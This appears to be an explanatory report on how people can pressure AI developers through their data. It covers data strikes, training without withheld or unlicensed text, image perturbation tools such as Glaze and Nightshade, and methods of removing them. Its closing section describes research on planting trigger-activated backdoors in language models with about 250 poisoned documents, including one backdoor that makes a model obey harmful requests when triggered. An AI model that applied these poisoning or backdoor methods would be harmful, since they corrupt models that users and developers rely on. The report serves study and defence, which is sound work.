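|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.71% | 0.64% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25–34 | 0.38% | 0.30% | 1.3 |
| Women | 0.38% | 0.09% | 4.2 |
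| Under 18 | 0.27% | 0.03% | 9.0 |

This is probably because the recommender predicts a teenager's taste mainly from people who rate films similarly. Under-18s supplied about 27,000 of the million ratings, and when half of them strike, few other users can replace them. Men's ratings, which made up three quarters of the total, inform everyone's recommendations.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Groups with more unusual viewing habits tended to have higher ratios, with a correlation of 0.55, but a few extreme groups accounted for most of this correlation. A rank-based correlation, which gives extreme groups less weight, was 0.18 and not statistically significant. When half of the artists struck, recommendations for the other artists improved slightly.

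A strike by women over a company's discriminatory practices would therefore mostly worsen the service for other women. The worse service might lead some of them to move to a competitor, which would help the strike, and others to refuse to join it. Vincent and colleagues also warn that a company could run the same simulation on its own, better data to find out which groups it can ignore without much loss.

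They regard their results as a lower bound on a strike's effect, because they did not count users who would leave a service after its recommendations got worse. But the effect could also be smaller than they found, because their simulated recommender learns only from star ratings. A real service can also learn from what people watch, and strikers who keep watching still supply that data unless they hide it.

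### Giving the data to a competitor

Small strikes fail because a large company is on the flat part of the learning curve, where losing some data adds few errors. Extra data help a small competitor more because it is still on the steep part. In the example formula, a large company that loses 20% of its data makes 2.3% more errors. A competitor whose data grow from 1% to 20% of the large company's original amount makes 26% fewer errors, which closes about 70% of the gap in error rates between the two.

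Vincent and Hecht call such gifts conscious data contribution. Contributors need not leave the large company, because both companies can hold a copy of the same data. The researchers simulated the idea on four tasks: predicting film ratings, recommending Pinterest images, sorting small photographs into ten classes and detecting abusive comments. They measured how far the small company had caught up:

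(small company's score − baseline) / (large company's score − baseline)

The baseline is usually the score of a model trained on only 1% of the data. If the baseline is 50% accuracy, the large company's model reaches 100% and donated data raises the small company's model to 70%, the small company's gain over the baseline is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of the large company's. If the contributors also delete their data from the large company and its accuracy drops to 90%, the ratio rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

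The small company closed 80% of the gap between the baseline and the best case with data from 10% of users on the Pinterest task and 20% on the others. The size of that gain varied by task. On abusive comments, 20% of the data raised the score from about 0.9 to 0.96, on a scale that ends at 1. On photographs, 20% of the data raised accuracy from about 10%, which is no better than guessing, to 84%. Also deleting the data from the large company added little, raising the result by at most 0.05 when 30% of users took part.

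These figures measure how well the small company serves the people who gave it their data. When Vincent and Hecht tested the two recommenders on all users, including non-contributors, the benefit rose only in proportion to the number of contributors. A competitor with data from a fifth of users would serve that fifth well but have little to offer new users until they contributed their own data.

The method also requires a competitor that can afford to train a comparable model. Vincent and Hecht chose models that are cheap to retrain, and note that a language model like GPT-3 may be too expensive to study this way. A small developer of language models can already copy the public web, so donated data help only if they include material that isn't there, such as private conversations. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* points out that chat histories are mostly plain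 text and easy to export, so someone who joins a boycott like QuitGPT could take theirs to another service.

### Language models trained without the withheld text

The recommender results apply only partly to chatbots. The largest effect of a data strike on a recommender is that the strikers lose their own personalised recommendations, but a writer who blocks a crawler still gets the same chatbot as everyone else. That leaves only the harm to other users, which was already small on the larger film dataset.

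Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured this harm for text. From a large collection of educational web pages, they removed every page from sites that, as of January 2025, refused at least one AI crawler on a list. These pages held 8% of the tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the full and the reduced collection. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5% with the full collection and 42.8% with the reduced one. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which held about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%.

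Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so those trained on the reduced collection saw less varied text but the same amount of it. This is a fair test for an owner with more text than it can use, but not for one running short of text. Many withheld articles also survive as copies on other sites. Before the removal, 0.35% of documents shared a 50-word passage with a *New York Times* page, and afterwards 0.27% still did.

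The losses appeared in particular areas. Models trained without the refused pages did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool language models. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text, then finished its training with or without refused pages on one subject. Adding pages from medical sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public-health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding pages from news sites or from mathematics and science sites did not consistently raise its scores. After much shorter training, the medical pages also made little difference.

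Experiments on small models may understate the loss from withholding data. Fan and colleagues prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *Times* articles, on which guessing would score 25%. Their model scored 28.9% when trained with the withheld pages and 27.5% without them. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, scored 89.8%. The small model retained so little from the newspaper that removing the articles could barely lower its score. The researchers leave open whether larger models would lose more.

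Developers can also apply a site's refusal to pages that crawlers copied before the site objected. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose developers did this and lost more text in English than in other languages.

Withholding data does more damage where text is scarcer. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained Norwegian models with 7 billion parameters, with the consent of Norwegian rights-holders. They compared a training collection of 40 billion words, which left out publishers' protected books and newspapers, with one of 82 billion words that included them. The larger collection improved results on 28 tasks by an average of 6.7%.

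De la Rosa and colleagues gave the first model further training on one kind of text at a time to find out which kinds mattered. Newspapers improved its results by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%. Fiction worsened them by 1.4% but made the model's writing more varied. Some of the gains may come from the extra training and not from the texts.

The advantage nearly vanished when both versions started from Mistral 7B, a finished model trained mostly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral had already learned from so much text that more made little difference, or that its undisclosed training data included similar material. In either case, an owner could make up for most of what the publishers withheld by building on someone else's model.

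The same project then faced an actual refusal when some rights-holders, after seeing the results, disputed the agreements that had put their newspapers in the smaller collection. The team removed about a billion words, or 2.5% of that collection, and trained new models, which performed as well as the old ones. The example formula predicts that such a loss would raise error by only about 0.25%, too little to notice.

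### Using only openly licensed text

A developer could train a model only on openly licensed and public-domain text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma, on 1 trillion tokens of it. Comma beat models of the same size and training compute on more than half of the tests, but those models, such as the first Llama, were from 2023.

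The model did best on academic knowledge and programming and fell behind on two tests about everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that one of those tests depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. Their collection mostly lacks this kind of text, such as an answer about adjusting bicycle gears. If hobbyists and bloggers withheld their writing together, a model might lose practical common sense sooner than its knowledge of science.

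The other limit is the quantity of text. To train a second model on 2 trillion tokens, the team reused the same collection and repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. This comparison can't show how much of its lead comes from unlicensed text, because Qwen3 8B also had far more training and newer methods.

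Developers also disagree about which text counts as open. Kandpal and colleagues accept licences that require anyone who adapts a work to share the result on the same terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a mainly Dutch collection, excludes text under these licences because they might oblige a developer to release its model on those terms. An open licence also doesn't show that the writer wanted the text to be used to train an AI model. Training a model only on openly licensed text shows what other data an owner can do without, but many of the people who supplied that text may have had no say in this use either.

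### Scarce expertise and its substitutes

*A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* argues that the few experts in a narrow field now have the most leverage, but it offers no experiment to support this. The medical results of Fan and colleagues lend this view some support, and there is also a more direct test.

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed an outcome. Leaving out articles with restrictive or missing licences cut the training set by almost half, from 2,657 articles to 1,431. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points, from 94.1% to 92.9%, but this meant about a fifth more errors. The example formula would predict a rise of only 6 or 7%, so these specialist articles contributed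 more to accuracy than general text would.

Li also relied on labels that have been public since 2019, so the people who made them can no longer withhold them. Experts have this kind of leverage only while their knowledge is unpublished.

Evaluation data also give leverage, because an owner without good test questions can still train a model but can't tell how often it is wrong. Fan and colleagues had this problem with their science test, which mostly tested recall of textbook facts, so they could not determine whether removing science sites had damaged the model's reasoning. None of these simulations takes test data away from an owner, so the claim that experts could win concessions by withholding such data is untested.

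Owners can also hire other experts. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites a news report that Mercor, a start-up that connects AI developers with specialists, was discussing an investment that would value it at $10 billion. This suggests that expertise is scarce enough to be worth a lot of money, but also that an owner in dispute with some specialists would have somewhere to look for replacements.

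The guide predicts that owners will turn to licensed, private and synthetic data (text generated by another model), and argues that this only shifts leverage towards whatever is still scarce. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a dataset that combines openly licensed text with other material its makers consider legally safer, including a large synthetic part. Models trained on it did better than those trained on other permissively licensed datasets, and came close to those trained on datasets with more copyrighted text.

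The size of the model affects this comparison. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares nine collections by training models of different sizes on them. Models trained on *MixtureVitae* ranked near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters, but at 1.7 billion they had caught up with those trained on the educational web pages that Fan and colleagues used. These results do not show how much the synthetic text in *MixtureVitae* contributed, because the collection also contains unusual amounts of mathematics, code and worked instructions.

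If a model learned from a writer's articles before she withdrew them, the synthetic text it generates can pass some of that learning to the next model without anyone copying the articles again. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text from their collection because it is unsettled whether developers may openly license the output of models trained on unlicensed work. An owner willing to take that legal risk can keep using much of what earlier models learned. Strikers therefore have more bargaining power if they hold information that no model has yet learned, such as this year's trial results or repair notes kept inside a workshop.

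## Laboratory tests on pictures altered before training

Illustrators can't easily withhold their pictures, because they find clients by showing their work online. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how image generators forced artists to choose between continuing to post their work and losing their main form of advertising. Mignon Zakuga, who paints book covers and game art, saw would-be clients leave her waiting list and use AI pictures that often resembled her own (Scientific American, *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*). Several free programs now let artists add a perturbation to a picture before publishing it, meant to mislead any model that trains on it.

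### How an image generator links words to pictures

A text-to-image model learns from pictures with captions. LAION, a collection that many developers use, holds 5 billion pictures from 3 billion web pages, and its makers filtered out little except pictures whose captions were very short or didn't match. Suppose an illustrator's watercolour of a dog is in such a collection, with the caption "a dog in a forest". Training then works roughly like this:

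1. A feature extractor, Φ, turns the picture x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), which records its objects, colours and style in compressed form.
2. A generator, G, reads the caption s and predicts those numbers, G(s).
3. The developer adjusts G until its predictions come close to the real features across the whole collection.

When somebody later types a prompt, G predicts a list of features and a decoder turns them into a picture. The picture for "dog" therefore depends on the features of the training pictures with "dog" in their captions. If the illustrator can change her watercolour's features, Φ(x), while it looks the same to people, she can change what the model learns from it.

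Someone who wants to imitate an artist usually downloads a trained model, such as Stable Diffusion, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small set of the artist's pictures with the artist's name in the captions. About 20 pictures are enough, and the training took Shan and colleagues an average of 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

### How Glaze changes a picture's style

The group that built Glaze had already built the face cloak Fawkes, but found that it worked poorly against image generators. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity. A generator has to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also record details such as where a dog stands and what colour the trees are. A cloak that shifts all of these features at once reaches the limit on visible change before it has moved the style far, so Glaze concentrates the change on style.

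For the watercolour, the program first picks a target style T that is clearly unlike the illustrator's, say Van Gogh's oils. It then has a style-transfer model, Ω, repaint her picture in that style, with the same dog in the same place. This version is only a guide, and she never publishes it. Finally, the program searches for a perturbation δ:

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

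Dist is the distance between two lists of features. |δ| is an estimate of how different the altered picture looks to a person, and p is the limit on that difference. The illustrator posts the altered picture, x + δ.

Suppose that Φ produced only two numbers, one for content and one for style. Her watercolour might be at (4, 2) and the Van Gogh version at (4, 9). Because the content already matches, the search can use all of the permitted change to shift the style. If it reaches (4, 7), a model trained on the result associates her name with a style much closer to Van Gogh's than to hers. A smaller shift may also be enough, because a generator's output varies continuously, and an imitator has little use for a picture halfway between watercolour and thick oil strokes.

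Shan and colleagues tested this with pictures by 4 working artists and 195 historical ones. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a weaker model, DALL·E-mega, on each artist's pictures and asked artists to compare the imitations with the originals. The figures below are the share of ratings in which the artists judged the protection successful or very successful. All rows except the last are for Stable Diffusion.

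| Test | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| Working artists, no Glaze | 4.6% |
| Working artists, with Glaze | 94.3% |
| Imitator uses a different feature extractor | over 90% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's pictures have Glaze | 87.2% |
| Imitator adds noise or compresses the pictures, then repairs the output | over 85% |
| Imitator trains the model to resist cloaks | over 88% |
| Commercial imitation service, with Glaze | over 92% |

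The last row is rare evidence of an effect on a commercial product. Scenario.gg let customers upload pictures and get back a model of their style, but did not disclose its method. When the researchers uploaded unprotected pictures, raters judged the imitation a failure at most 7.2% of the time. The test used a fine-tuning service in 2023, so it does not show that Glaze affects a large generator trained on billions of pictures.

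Artists also counted the protection as successful when the imitation was simply ugly. That makes sense if the aim is to stop people selling copies, but it makes the result depend on how skilfully the researchers imitated an artist. A better imitator might get a clean picture where the researchers got a noisy one.

### Hönig's tests with ordinary image tools

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate artists more successfully using only tools that were already public. They tested Glaze, a similar tool called Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth, which was designed to stop people generating fake pictures of a particular person. For each of five historical and five contemporary artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and then generated pictures for ten prompts.

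Five paid online workers then compared each result with one from a model trained on unprotected pictures by the same artist. The success rate is the share of comparisons in which the workers chose the imitation from the model trained on protected pictures. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked almost perfectly.

Glaze did worse than expected even before the researchers tried to remove the protection. They used a standard public training script, which differed from the toolmakers' own in its software library, model and settings. With this script, 30% of imitations trained on protected pictures beat those trained on unprotected ones. Based on the original Glaze figures, the expected share was at most 10%, because an imitation from protected pictures can win only if imitation fails for the unprotected pictures (4% of cases) or succeeds for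 the protected ones (6%). An artist can't choose the imitator's script, so a protection that depends on it is fragile.

The researchers then tried to remove the perturbations. Their best method, noisy upscaling, covers a picture's fine detail, including the perturbation, with random noise and then uses another generative model to redraw what was lost. It raised the median success rate above 40% for all three tools. An imitator can also try several methods and keep the best picture. When Hönig and colleagues chose the best result from four methods for each prompt, the pictures for most artists protected by Glaze were indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected work. Adding noise alone also weakened the protection considerably, although the Glaze Project, the University of Chicago team behind the tool, says added noise does not break it.

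The test covered only ten artists, and how well the tools protected them varied a lot. The raters were laypeople, because most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' failings. Laypeople may miss differences that a painter would see, though they may also resemble the people who buy illustrations. The artists who looked safest may just have been hard to copy, since imitations made from their unprotected pictures tended to be poor too.

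In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the toolmakers rejected an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, partly because it worked poorly for contemporary artists whose work the base model hadn't already learned. That objection doesn't apply to noisy upscaling, which reached 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

The Glaze Project accepted that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on the second. It objected mainly that the method destroys part of the picture, because the more of the perturbation it removes, the more original brushwork it replaces with guesses. This hurts imitation most when the pictures have faces, textured paint or strong contrast. Cartoons and other art with smooth, flat colours are easier to clean because they have little texture to lose. The team first judged the damage with its own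 version of the method, and later acknowledged that Hönig's code gave better pictures. It also changed Glaze to resist the method, but supported the new version, 2.1, only with sample pictures rather than a study like Hönig's.

The two groups disagree more deeply about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that an ineffective tool may persuade artists to post pictures they would otherwise keep private. The Glaze Project compares its tools to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. The warning matters most for artists who could keep a portfolio private. Artists who have to post to find clients risk little more than time and some visible quality by adding a perturbation that might fail.

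### How Nightshade changes what a picture shows

Glaze protects an individual artist from imitators. Nightshade, from the same group, attacks the links an image generator learns between ordinary words and pictures. It is intended for use against developers who collect pictures without permission.

The crude method is to post mislabelled pictures. Shawn Shan, who led the work, told The Markup (2023) that enough cat pictures captioned as dogs would teach a model to connect "dog" with cats, but that people and machines can easily spot the mismatch. In the group's tests, it also took 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pictures to corrupt a single word such as "dog".

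Nightshade keeps the true caption and changes the features instead. For the watercolour, the program chooses another object, say a cat, and generates an example picture of one, a. It then searches for a perturbation:

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(a)), subject to |δ| < p

Nightshade solves the same problem as Glaze, but with a different target. In the two-number example, Glaze moved the second number, which stood for style, while Nightshade mainly moves the first, from "dog" towards "cat". A person sees a watercolour of a dog with a correct caption, but the generator learns to produce the features of a cat when prompted for "dog". Nightshade also uses the same wrong object for every picture of a dog, so that all the poisoned pictures shift the generator's output in the same direction.

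The group tested Nightshade on a model it trained from scratch and on three published models it trained further. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a prompt in SDXL, a newer version of Stable Diffusion. The effect spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy". Prompts about unrelated things still worked. Poisoning hundreds of concepts at once left the model unable to draw much.

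A hundred altered pictures can affect a model that has learned from hundreds of millions because they compete only with pictures that have the same word in their captions, and most words are rare. In a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures, the group found that over 92% of the concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures.

That is still up to 240,000 pictures per concept, far more than 100. The other part of the explanation is that the group continued training SDXL on another 100,000 ordinary pictures. At 0.04%, only 40 of those would show a given concept, so the poisoned pictures could outnumber them, just as the freelancers in the theory of collective action outnumbered the few ordinary résumés that contained their dash. An owner who trained from scratch on all 600 million pictures would have far more clean examples of each word. Poisoning hundreds of concepts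 with 100 pictures each also adds tens of thousands of poisoned pictures, a large share of a run with 100,000 others.

SDXL is a real product, but the researchers did the poisoned training themselves. None of these tests shows Nightshade changing a commercial generator that its owner trained on pictures from the web. An owner who noticed that the prompt "dog" produced cats could also go back to the previous version of the model.

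### LightShed and later removal methods

The laboratory tests of Nightshade assumed that the poisoned pictures reach training. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's owner could detect them before training. The system recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones.

If an owner's filter did as well as this, two in every 10,000 poisoned pictures would get through. To get 100 past it, artists would have to publish about 500,000 poisoned pictures of the same concept. Real filters may do worse, because pictures on the web vary more than those in a test and the toolmakers can change their programs. But even a filter that caught 90% would raise the number needed from 100 to 1,000.

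LightShed relies on the tools being available to everyone, which let its makers run Nightshade on pictures they chose and produce as many pairs of clean and poisoned pictures as they needed. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the system uses these pairs. A neural network learns from them to reconstruct the perturbation in a picture while ignoring what the picture shows. For a clean picture, the reconstruction contains almost nothing. If a reconstruction contains more than a set amount of information, the system treats the picture as protected and subtracts the reconstruction to approximate the original.

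This works because the perturbations are more regular than the pictures that carry them. The Glaze Project keeps its source code private to make such attacks harder, but this does not stop a method that needs only the program's output. Foerster and colleagues suggest making the perturbations less regular and more varied across the picture. They also report that one trained system can recognise the perturbations of several tools, so an owner might not need a separate filter for each.

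An owner who could only detect the poisoned pictures would probably delete them, which would at least keep the artists' work out of the model. LightShed removes even that protection by restoring the pictures for use in training. Its makers release the code only to researchers who ask for it, and their project page describes the work as a chance to develop attack and defence together. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk.

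LightShed is limited because it learns from examples of known tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that it failed to remove Mist's perturbations. People judged the clean version better than LightShed's for more than 85% of the pictures.

The same study got better results with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can redraw pictures. In 87% to 100% of pairs, participants thought GPT-4o's version matched the intended content better than the versions from LightShed and noisy upscaling. They found less noise in it every time. This weakens the toolmakers' argument that an imitator loses image quality by removing the alterations. It also suggests that removal will become easier even if nobody works on it, because better image editors can also be better at removing the alterations.

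### Making unlicensed pictures more expensive

Nightshade's makers say that it puts "a small incremental price on each piece of data scraped" without permission, in a statement reproduced in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into 'Poison' for Generative AI Image Engines*. They do not claim that it will stop companies from building image generators. If unlicensed pictures become expensive enough to use, buying licences becomes a realistic alternative. By contrast, they say, model trainers can ignore lists of artists who have opted out "with zero consequences" (quoted in MediaNama, 2024).

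By this standard, a poisoned picture can succeed even if the model's owner catches it, because the owner has had to pay for the filter. The owner also has to pay to check clean pictures, since it can't otherwise tell which ones are poisoned, so a few thousand artists could in principle make a company check billions of files.

For altered pictures to push companies towards buying licences, filtering them out has to cost a lot compared with a licence, and it probably doesn't. Suppose that checking a picture costs a hundredth of a cent. Checking 5 billion would cost $500,000, close to the roughly $600,000 that Shan and colleagues give for training Stable Diffusion. Licensing the same pictures, even at ten cents each, would cost $500 million, a thousand times as much. The filter would still be a serious expense for a small developer, though a company could build it once and use it for every later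 model.

The argument that poisoning encourages companies to buy licences is stronger when they need few pictures. A company that wants a few thousand unaltered works in a particular style might prefer to license them from the artist rather than clean altered copies and check the results. None of the laboratory tests measured what owners spend on filtering or whether poisoned pictures have led anyone to buy a licence.

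### Unlearnable images

A third kind of perturbation has no false target. It tries to make a picture useless for training, most often against classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced the idea with what it calls error-minimising noise. In the notation for training used earlier, the problem is:

minimise Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over both θ and every δᵢ in the allowed set S

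Suppose the owner of a collection of animal photographs adds noise that makes every dog easy for a classifier to label correctly. During training, the error on the dogs drops almost to zero at once, so the classifier learns little about ears or fur. It relies on the noise instead, and fails on new dog photographs, which lack the noise.

Adversarial examples instead raise a classifier's error, but *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* found that they can also spoil a training set. In both cases, the classifier learns a connection that is absent from ordinary pictures.

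Glaze, Nightshade and unlearnable noise suit different people. Glaze makes a model trained to imitate an artist learn the wrong style, while Nightshade makes an image generator learn the wrong object. Unlearnable noise is closest to withholding data, because the model's owner gains nothing from having the picture, though people can still see it. It is a weak way to damage a general model, because if only some dog pictures carry the noise, a classifier can still learn what dogs look like from the rest.

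*Unlearnable Examples* reports that the noise worked whether it covered a whole picture or only a small patch, and that it survived common ways of filtering data. People could compute the noise on a public dataset and apply it to their own pictures. It also worked in a case study on face recognition. The paper predicts many practical obstacles to using it on a large scale.

One countermeasure is the defence that Mądry and colleagues tested, training on perturbed pictures. It brings back the error that the noise had removed, so the classifier has something to learn from again. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) answered with noise that anticipates the owner's perturbation, ρ:

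minimise, over θ and every δᵢ, the sum of max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ + ρᵢ, yᵢ), where the maximum is over each allowed ρᵢ

The noise now has to keep the error low even after the owner changes the pictures, within a set limit, to raise it as much as possible. This protects against one known training method. An owner can still choose another, and Hönig and colleagues conclude from earlier research that such noise never protects adequately against an owner who does.

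### What the programs require and how they affect a picture

Glaze and Nightshade are free and require no knowledge of machine learning. Time is the main obstacle for people without a suitable computer. The first version of Glaze needed 1.2 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, told VentureBeat that Glaze 2 is roughly twice as fast, with some older cards going from four minutes to two. Version 2.2 for Windows is now available and supports Nvidia's 50-series cards, according to the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade*.

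After releasing Glaze, the team learned that many artists work on phones and tablets, so in August 2023 it opened WebGlaze, a free service that runs Glaze on rented servers. Access is by invitation only, and artists who use generative AI cannot join. The service depends on research grants.

Nightshade takes more time to use. The Decoder's *Artists can now poison their AI foes with Nightshade* reports that the extra software is about 4 gigabytes. On Windows, Nightshade can use a graphics card only if it is a supported Nvidia model with more than 4 gigabytes of memory. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* warns that without such a card, a 20-minute job can take five hours if other large programs are open. At 20 minutes each, a portfolio of 200 pictures would take nearly three days of continuous computing.

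The user also has to check the tag that the program suggests, a single word for the picture's main subject. A wrong tag or a missing caption weakens the poison, because the model has to be trained on the word and the picture together. The guide advises against telling people that a picture has been altered with Nightshade, since trainers could then filter it out. Keeping this secret would make little difference if trainers used a detector like LightShed.

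How visible a perturbation is depends on the picture. It is hard to see among rough brushstrokes but shows up on a plain blue sky. It is therefore most noticeable in art with flat colours, such as cartoons, and the toolmakers themselves say it is also easiest to remove from such art.

Glaze users can choose a weaker or stronger setting. In the original Glaze study, over 92% of artists said they would post pictures with the standard perturbation, and almost a third would accept one four times as strong, which is plainly visible. Quadrupling the limit raised the rated success only from 93.3% to 96.1%. The Glaze Project says that version 2.0 greatly reduced the visible changes on flat colours. When Hönig and colleagues ran that version at its highest setting, they saw stronger changes over the whole picture than before, and no better protection against noisy upscaling.

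The Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* warns artists whose style might be copied not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone, because it does not hide style. It recommends applying Nightshade first and Glaze second, although the effects of the two programs add up and leave more visible marks. An artist who uses Nightshade to put pressure on companies therefore accepts an extra loss of quality, while any benefit from higher costs for scrapers goes to all artists, including those who did not use it.

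### Pictures that are already online

All these tools share a weakness that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues pointed out in face cloaks. The artist commits to a perturbation first, and whoever trains a model on the picture can adapt to it later.

The program Glaze came out in March 2023. Hönig and colleagues published noisy upscaling in June 2024, and the toolmakers responded with version 2.1. An artist who had posted 20 pictures processed with the first version could download the new one, process the originals again and replace the files on her website, as the Glaze Project expects artists to do. But an imitator who had saved the 20 files in 2023, or who found them in a web archive, could still clean those with noisy upscaling. The pictures may have been vulnerable even before June 2024, because the techniques that Hönig and colleagues combined existed before Glaze did.

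This problem is worse because imitation requires few pictures. Shan and colleagues found that Glaze still worked fairly well when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected with it, which suggests that new, protected work could gradually dilute the old. But in that test, the imitator's training set included both protected and unprotected pictures. An imitator who knows when Glaze came out can train only on older pictures, such as 20 from 2022. Shan and colleagues accept that older pictures alone are enough to imitate established artists, whose style has settled and whose work is already in many collections. They suggest asking art sites to remove those pictures, but this wouldn't remove the copies that people have already made.

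Beginners are better off, since they can protect every picture from the first one on, and an artist whose style changes may not mind losing control of the old one. But both still depend on no one finding a way to remove today's perturbations while the style is worth copying. Nightshade doesn't have to last as long, because it has done its damage once an owner trains on the picture. But an owner who stores a poisoned collection today can run next year's filter over it before training the next model, and the artist has no way of finding out.

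## Laboratory tests on language models: poisoned text and code

People who poison text can't make changes too small to see, as they could by shifting a pixel's value in an image by one step in 255. They instead need documents that nobody inspects, extra lines of code that do nothing when the program runs, or a web page whose source differs from what appears on screen. The amount of poison they need depends heavily on what they want the model to do.

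### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest test so far of poisoned text. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the larger models in this group learned from much more text. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got either half or double that number of tokens per parameter. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each one.

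Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase not found in ordinary writing, and then random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input, but write normally otherwise.

To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(tₖ)), summed over all T tokens

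Here p(tₖ) is the probability the model assigned to the k-th token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

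The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents. The last column gives approximate values near the end of training, taken from Anthropic's published charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
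| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

Poisoned documents made up a 22 times larger share of the smallest model's training data than of the largest model's, yet the smallest model showed the weakest effect. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size. In the successful runs, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after roughly 150 to 250.

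### Why the number hardly grows

Clean text never contains the trigger, so it can't teach the model what should follow it. Another trillion clean tokens would reduce the poison's share of the data but wouldn't teach the model a different response to the trigger. For an ideal classifier, the theorem by Hardt and colleagues similarly guarantees that a group of any size will succeed if its signal never occurs in ordinary data.

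One hundred documents were too few because a real network, unlike an ideal classifier, learns by many small adjustments, each based on a batch of examples. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that an attack requires a certain number of adjustments that involve the poison. When they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, so that the same poison led to fewer adjustments, the attack required more poisoned examples in total. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any slight effect of dilution.

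The pattern also held for other backdoors. The researchers took Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a finished chatbot model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger came with them. This formula fitted the results closely:

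success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only three or four, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The formula describes the range that the researchers tested and may not hold beyond it.

### What further clean training does

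Souly and colleagues tested whether some of their backdoors survive further training, but not the gibberish one. At least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiment, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

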